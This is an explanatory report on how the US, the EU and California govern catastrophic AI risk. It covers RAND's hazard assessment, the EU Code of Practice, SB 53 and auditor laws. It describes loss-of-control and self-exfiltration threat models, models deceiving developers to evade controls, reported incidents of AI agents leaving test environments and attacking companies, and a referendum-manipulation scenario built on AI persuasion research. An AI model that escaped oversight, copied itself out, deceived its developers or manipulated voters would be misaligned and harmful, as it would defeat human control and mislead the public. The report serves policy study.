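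Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap without an outside shock. He also asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe if the US restricted the release of model weights. Edouard Harris answered that nobody can undo the release of a model. Brooks (2025) worries more about concentrated power, and warns in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

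Gladstone also argued that regulation would not help China, because its rules would affect only a few developers and better security would make it harder for rivals to steal American models. Mowshowitz found this convincing for a higher threshold, but thought that limits as low as those in the example would drive development abroad. He also criticised Gladstone for not answering what he considered the best argument against regulation, that governments often do it badly.

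Licensing could be expensive even without a cap. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after releasing a model to earn good profits before competitors catch up. A ten-week approval process could take up much of that time.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

RAND's assessment began with a law that Congress passed in December 2022. The law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent worldwide dictatorship would not count as existential under this definition if humanity survived, although many philosophers would call it existential.

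The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies", but it does not name AI. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the Secretary has to give such estimates only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible".

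The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a research centre that RAND runs for the government to do the analysis and include AI in it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared six hazards. It appeared in October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report to Congress.

### How RAND compared six hazards

Willis and colleagues described the worst consequences of each hazard in words, gave a likelihood where they could, and rated the quality of the evidence.

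| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions, among other things | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | An impact that devastates an area the size of a country about every 100,000 years; global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
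| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemics | No figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | About once every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects |

For natural hazards, these figures are enough to answer the question Congress asked. A supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of about 0.2% over 30 years. For an asteroid that could devastate a country, the chance is about 0.03%. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. The likelihood also depends on what developers and governments decide to do. The likelihood of nuclear war depends on people's decisions too, but physicists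 know what a nuclear weapon does when it explodes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how current AI could threaten humanity, and without them it is difficult to build a model.

RAND therefore treated AI largely as something that changes other risks. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, the result would be a pandemic, which researchers already know a good deal about. A hazard list can also count the same deaths twice if it treats AI and pandemics as unrelated. But Willis and colleagues also included the possibility of AI destabilising governments and economies or leaving people without meaningful power, and their chart shows "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

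The comparison shows where the evidence is good and where research is most needed. It cannot rank AI against asteroids, and a reader might easily mistake weak evidence for low risk. It also suits sudden events better than gradual ones. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the assessment, said at a RAND event in 2024 that the danger that concerned him was "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time". Such a process can't sensibly be expressed as one event every so many years.

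Questions about expertise and funding apply to RAND too. Only two members of the project team were listed for AI, although two peer reviewers gave feedback on the whole report. RAND does contract research for the federal government, so it could benefit from the larger federal research programme it recommended.

RAND's advice was easier to accept than Gladstone's but gave officials less to act on. Willis and colleagues recommended developing plans when a risk assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it, but said the one for AI did not. They also recommended adapting plans to uncertainty that research cannot remove, but marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because its pathways and outcomes were so uncertain. Gladstone's call for contingency plans was better advice, because hospitals need a way to work without their computers whether or not anyone can estimate the probability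 of an AI-assisted cyberattack. The two reports were closer on prevention, since RAND listed a pause in AI development as a possible measure but did not recommend it.

### What became of the advice

Congress has not created Gladstone's licensing agency or capped training compute. In 2025 the Trump administration instead planned less regulation and more support for open-source models, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains. The campaign group ControlAI still wants to require developers to have a licence to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

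Milder forms of government approval have gained support, even from a company that would be subject to them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a House bill that would license the organisations that check frontier developers. Gladstone's plan, by contrast, would license the models themselves.

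RAND's way of describing the problem remains common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, also begins with how AI makes existing risks worse. Such an assessment could now draw on more evidence, including the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but the Act does not require another report until December 2033.

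## The European Union's rules on systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act places extra, legally binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect them. The duties normally begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, the same threshold above which training would be illegal in Gladstone's example. The EU allows training past this threshold but requires developers to assess the model's risks, reduce them and report to the Commission's AI Office.

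### The definition in Article 3(65)

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, includes the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. On a strict reading, a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily, such as bulk spam, is not systemic.

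The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, for example if millions of people use it, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with few users can therefore qualify if it could help one of them start an epidemic. The Commission does not have to wait for the harm to happen, because reasonably foreseeable effects count.

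Lastly, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to their customers. If a thousand companies build a model into their software, its faults can reach users of all those products. The definition sets no minimum for the number of deaths or the cost of damage.

### The compute threshold and how to contest it

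Applying this definition to every new model would be slow, so lawmakers added a shortcut. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission does not have to prove that such a model is dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

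Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, passes the threshold in under twelve days. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. A company that has planned a training run of several months will therefore usually have to report it before the run ends.

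The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. A company might try this if an expensive training run produced a mediocre model. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the duties apply. If the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission also has to publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk.

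### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 contains four duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against hackers and physical intruders. The legal text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires evaluation to include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The duty to assess risks covers a model's development as well as its sale and use.

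A company could satisfy such broad wording in many ways, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the work on its Safety and Security chapter with Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a company that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

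The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It then completes a full assessment before releasing a model.

The assessment starts with a search for risks. Signatories have to consider a wide range, including damage to the environment, loss of privacy and concentration of power, but they must always assess four:

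- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

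Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company writes scenarios for each risk, for example one in which a criminal group uses the model to break into hospitals. It collects outside evidence, such as records of past attacks, and tests the model, partly with open-ended exercises meant to reveal unexpected abilities. Then it traces the steps from the model to the harm and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

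The company compares the results with its risk tiers, the capability levels it defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. For the cyber model, the top tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The framework also describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when the company expects to reach the next one. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will take.

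The company has to leave a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the test, and users may get past the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards for the cyber model could include filtering its output or limiting early access to vetted security firms.

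The company also has to protect the model from theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and existing tools for large attacks. It must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. A model is exempt from these security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

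By the day it releases a model, a company must give the AI Office access to a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. It must send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

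Outside experts normally have to take part in the testing. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can avoid this only if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if its model is about as safe as one that already complies. For each risk in the 2024 survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it.

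Signatories also promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable. This promise covers internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model it has not released. But the full assessment and the report are due only when the company releases the model. Until then, lighter tests at points the company chooses may be enough. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office received a report on it.

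### Deadlines for serious incidents

A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a few days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
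| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Updates are due at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include an analysis of the cause.

These deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that does not notice what its AI agents are doing can leave an incident unreported without breaching them. The Code partly addresses this weakness by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in press reports and on social media.

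### Large-scale manipulation as a threat model

The Code requires risk tiers for manipulation, which is the least common of the four risks in company plans and which most developers had not covered.

A group that wants to change the result of a referendum anonymously needs a model that will argue the group's side and hide its own purpose. A commercial model may refuse, and its developer may notice the pattern of use, but the group can download an open-weight model and retrain it. The group then has to reach voters, for example through text messages or social media accounts. AI can write the first message but cannot easily supply thousands of verified accounts.

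AI adds the most in the third step, holding the conversations. If a million voters each talk to a human canvasser for 14 minutes, the work takes about 233,000 hours. A recent experiment paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost about £33 million. An AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less money. Each conversation then has to change the voter's mind, and the change has to last until the vote.

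The best evidence on AI's ability to change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2026. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a person, without telling them which, and asked them to rate the statement again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

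Most of the human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
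|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

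The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones, so a manipulator could use a model to persuade people even if its claims were inaccurate.

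A fourth experiment tested behaviour. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

### Why success in trials may not mean harm at scale

The evidence is much weaker for the final step in the threat model, making the change last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. An effect of 1.9 points on an attitude scale is not the same as 1.9% of votes. But a campaign could time its conversations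 for the week before a vote, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that their results would carry over to a whole population. Their paid participants spent a median of 14 minutes in a conversation, longer than most voters would give a stranger. Platforms verify accounts, which limits how many people a manipulator can reach. A message's reach tends to matter more than its persuasiveness, and people have limited attention and existing opinions that are hard to shift. Political advertising has a long record of small effects for similar reasons. People might also learn to dismiss arguments from AI, though so far labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive.

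These doubts are strongest for mass persuasion. The Code also covers the manipulation of a few important decision-makers, such as a minister's adviser, which doesn't require conversations with many people. But the participants in these trials were online survey-takers talking to strangers, so the results don't show how an experienced official would respond.

The evidence makes it hard to set sensible tiers for manipulation. A company can measure how far its model shifts opinions compared with a skilled person, and by that measure several models released by early 2026 would already exceed a "better than experts" tier. But the harm depends much more on who uses the model and how many people they reach, which a company can't measure by testing the model alone, so monitoring after release is probably at least as important for this risk as testing beforehand.

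### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also provides a check that does not depend on the developers. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk without being on the list. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons.

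An alert allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate after informing the board on which the member states sit, but does not oblige it to act. Alerts may be most useful for models below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1, because the presumption would not apply to them. If the panel suspected that such a model matched the most advanced ones, it could alert the Commission, which could then designate the model.

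### Enforcement since August 2026

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as Arab 48 reports. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) explains.

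A developer with inadequate safety measures faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to leading developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Some press reports overstated the scope of the safety inquiry by giving the figure of 30 for the safety questions.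 The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

On 6 November 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments and attacked other companies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said that requests for information were the usual first step and that formal investigations were possible.

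The Commission can request information from developers more easily than it can verify it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model earlier in 2026 without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it. OpenAI voluntarily offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission can now order an evaluation, and etailment reports that it is building its own secure test environments. Until those are ready, it will probably continue to rely on tests that developers run or arrange.

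### Objections to the rules

Critics of the compute threshold include the people who wrote the Code. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years. That is plausible because, at the chip prices assumed above for Gladstone's tiers, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, a small fraction of what the largest runs of 2025 cost. Capable models such as R1 can also stay below the threshold.

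Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology and be used alongside capability tests. Article 51 allows the European Commission to raise the threshold without a new Act. The consolidated law of July 2026 still has the original number. Compute remains useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but the current threshold is a poor guide to which ones are at the frontier.

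Another objection is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different tiers and both comply with the Code. Defenders can reply that a company has to set and justify its criteria before release, and that the AI Office can read them unredacted. CSET judges that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". But a company can revise its framework, as long as it records what it changed and why. The criteria therefore bind a developer less tightly than a regulator's limit would, and the system depends on the AI Office being willing to reject a weak justification.

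The rules also burden developers, because a full assessment requires specialist staff, outside evaluators and a long report for each major model. The European Commission replies in its guidance that most developers build on existing models and so avoid the heaviest duties. Small companies can write shorter reports, and a developer can reuse earlier work if a new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. These replies work well for a law that covers 15 companies, but they will be less convincing if the threshold stays where it is and brings in hundreds of models.

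The AI Office would have to read all those reports too. In July 2025 the chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, because Britain's institute had been more successful at recruiting experts from the leading AI companies.

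## California's expert report and the laws that followed

California, home to many of the leading AI companies, requires less of them than the European Union does. Its main law on catastrophic risk, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), makes the largest developers publish safety plans and follow them, but leaves the content of those plans mostly to the companies. The law grew out of an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing a stricter bill in September 2024.

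### The veto of SB 1047

The stricter bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee them. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill included a form of liability for "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

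Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one, yet the large one would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He also thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence.

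Newsom announced the expert group on the day of the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version in June. It took no position on any particular bill.

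### The case for acting before harm is proven

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argued that evidence for policy should include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, not only harm that has already happened. As an example, it noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI's harms seem easier to predict than they are, because physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb, but nobody has an equally good theory of what AI systems will do.

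The report's historical cases, such as tobacco, are more useful. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Weaker federal regulation also overrode tougher state efforts. In 1998 the companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

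The oil industry had similar private knowledge. In 1968 a report for its American trade association linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should draw on a company's expertise but have someone independent check its claims, which they called "trust but verify".

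The third case, the early internet, is about timing. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but by the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was very hard to change.

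These cases support disclosure strongly and restrictions less so. The tobacco and oil companies had evidence of harm and hid it, so a duty to publish would have helped. Nobody has shown that AI developers are hiding comparable proof of a coming catastrophe, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. All three cases also involve dangers that turned out to be real, and a fairer test of acting early would include some that turned out not to be.

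### What the experts recommended

The group's first concern was how little outsiders know about AI developers. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 34% for transparency about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release. The group wanted developers to disclose more in all three areas, and about their security and pre-release testing. It generally preferred publication to confidential reports, since journalists, academics and members of the public are often the first to notice harm.

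A company can only disclose what it knows, so Bommasani and colleagues also wanted independent researchers to test models. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and someone who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group supported a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test models in the public interest. Similar rules already protect people who look for security flaws in software.

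Most existing whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The group therefore suggested protecting a wider range of reports made in good faith.

The group recommended a reporting system for harm that occurs after release, like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list should be short at first, because broad criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones.

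Finally, the group advised lawmakers to choose which companies a law covers using a measure that fits the law's purpose. They can use a developer's size, a model's training cost, its test results or its number of users. Revenue makes sense if they want to spare start-ups, while test results are better for preventing misuse. The group treated training compute as a useful but imperfect stand-in that is available earlier.

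### From the report to SB 53

After the final report appeared, State Senator Scott Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares the law with the group's advice.

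| Recommendation | What SB 53 includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | Sources of training data and the effects of models in use |
| Independent assessment | Developers say how they use outside evaluators | A duty to use them, and a safe harbour for researchers |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks | Contractors; other employees have only the general whistleblower law |
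| Report incidents | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from the public | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| Keep thresholds up to date | A yearly review by the state's Department of Technology | Power for the department to change the thresholds itself |

SB 53 extends whistleblower protection to covered employees who report that a large developer has broken its own framework, because breaking the framework is now illegal.

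### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and the harm would be large enough: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model must contribute materially to that harm. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

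- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

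The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions as its model's output, but not a rival's chatbot. This avoids the weakness of judging each new model only by what it adds to the last one.

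The list of routes is narrower than the EU's. It omits large-scale manipulation. It also omits cyberattacks that a criminal directs closely with AI's help, because the second route covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

### Who has to comply, and with what

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Training at that scale would cost about $140 million at the chip prices used above for the EU, so Newsom signed a law with roughly the same cut-off as the bill he had vetoed for relying on size and cost. SB 53 requires much less of companies above the threshold, which makes a crude cut-off easier to defend. But his objection still applies, because the law covers only models designed for general use and would exclude a specialised biological design tool, however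 dangerous it was.

The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. Their frameworks must describe, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

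The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. California could therefore learn about a powerful model before the EU's AI Office, which gets a full report only at release.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office keeps the reports confidential and must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

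A large developer that fails to publish a required document or file a required report, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not appear in the penalty clause.

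### When does an incident count?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of harm above a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Developers therefore have to assess and manage that risk before anyone is hurt, and they can be penalised for failing to publish their plans. One criticism of the law, that the threshold comes into play only after a disaster, is wrong about the framework.

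The criticism is much stronger for incident reports. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a report on any theft of weights within five days. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

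Bommasani and colleagues had a good reason for recommending a short list, but they also wanted officials to revise it as they learned more. The need for revision became urgent in 2026, when AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. In September, Newsom ordered a study of several changes to state law, including a wider definition that would cover such incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

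### Audits in New York, Illinois and California

In 2025, the California group's report noted that New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. Both states have since passed laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, applies from January 2027 and extends the disclosure model to another large state. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which SB 53 does not require. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers that he withdrew earlier in 2026.

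An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They may not audit their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under this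 law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies some reason to pay for an audit, though nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it.

Newsom's September order sped up both laws. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

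### Disclosure without a duty to be safe

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company can comply with the law by writing a weak framework and following it. If a commitment becomes inconvenient, the company can change the framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Some scholars call the pursuit of openness without real change "transparency washing".

Bommasani and colleagues replied that public disclosure lets governments, reporters and researchers put pressure on companies, which may then compete to look safer. The ban on false statements helps, because a company that exaggerates its precautions now faces legal risk. But they also concluded from their own tobacco case that transparency alone is not enough, since a company can mislead the public even when the evidence is available. By that standard, SB 53 enacted the "trust" part of their advice but left most of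 the "verify" part for later.

A new panel has now proposed filling that gap. Newsom's order had asked for recommendations by mid-November 2026, and the four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, went well beyond disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would:

- make independent audits mandatory
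- let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system
- cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees
- allow the state to limit the use of AI to design AI.

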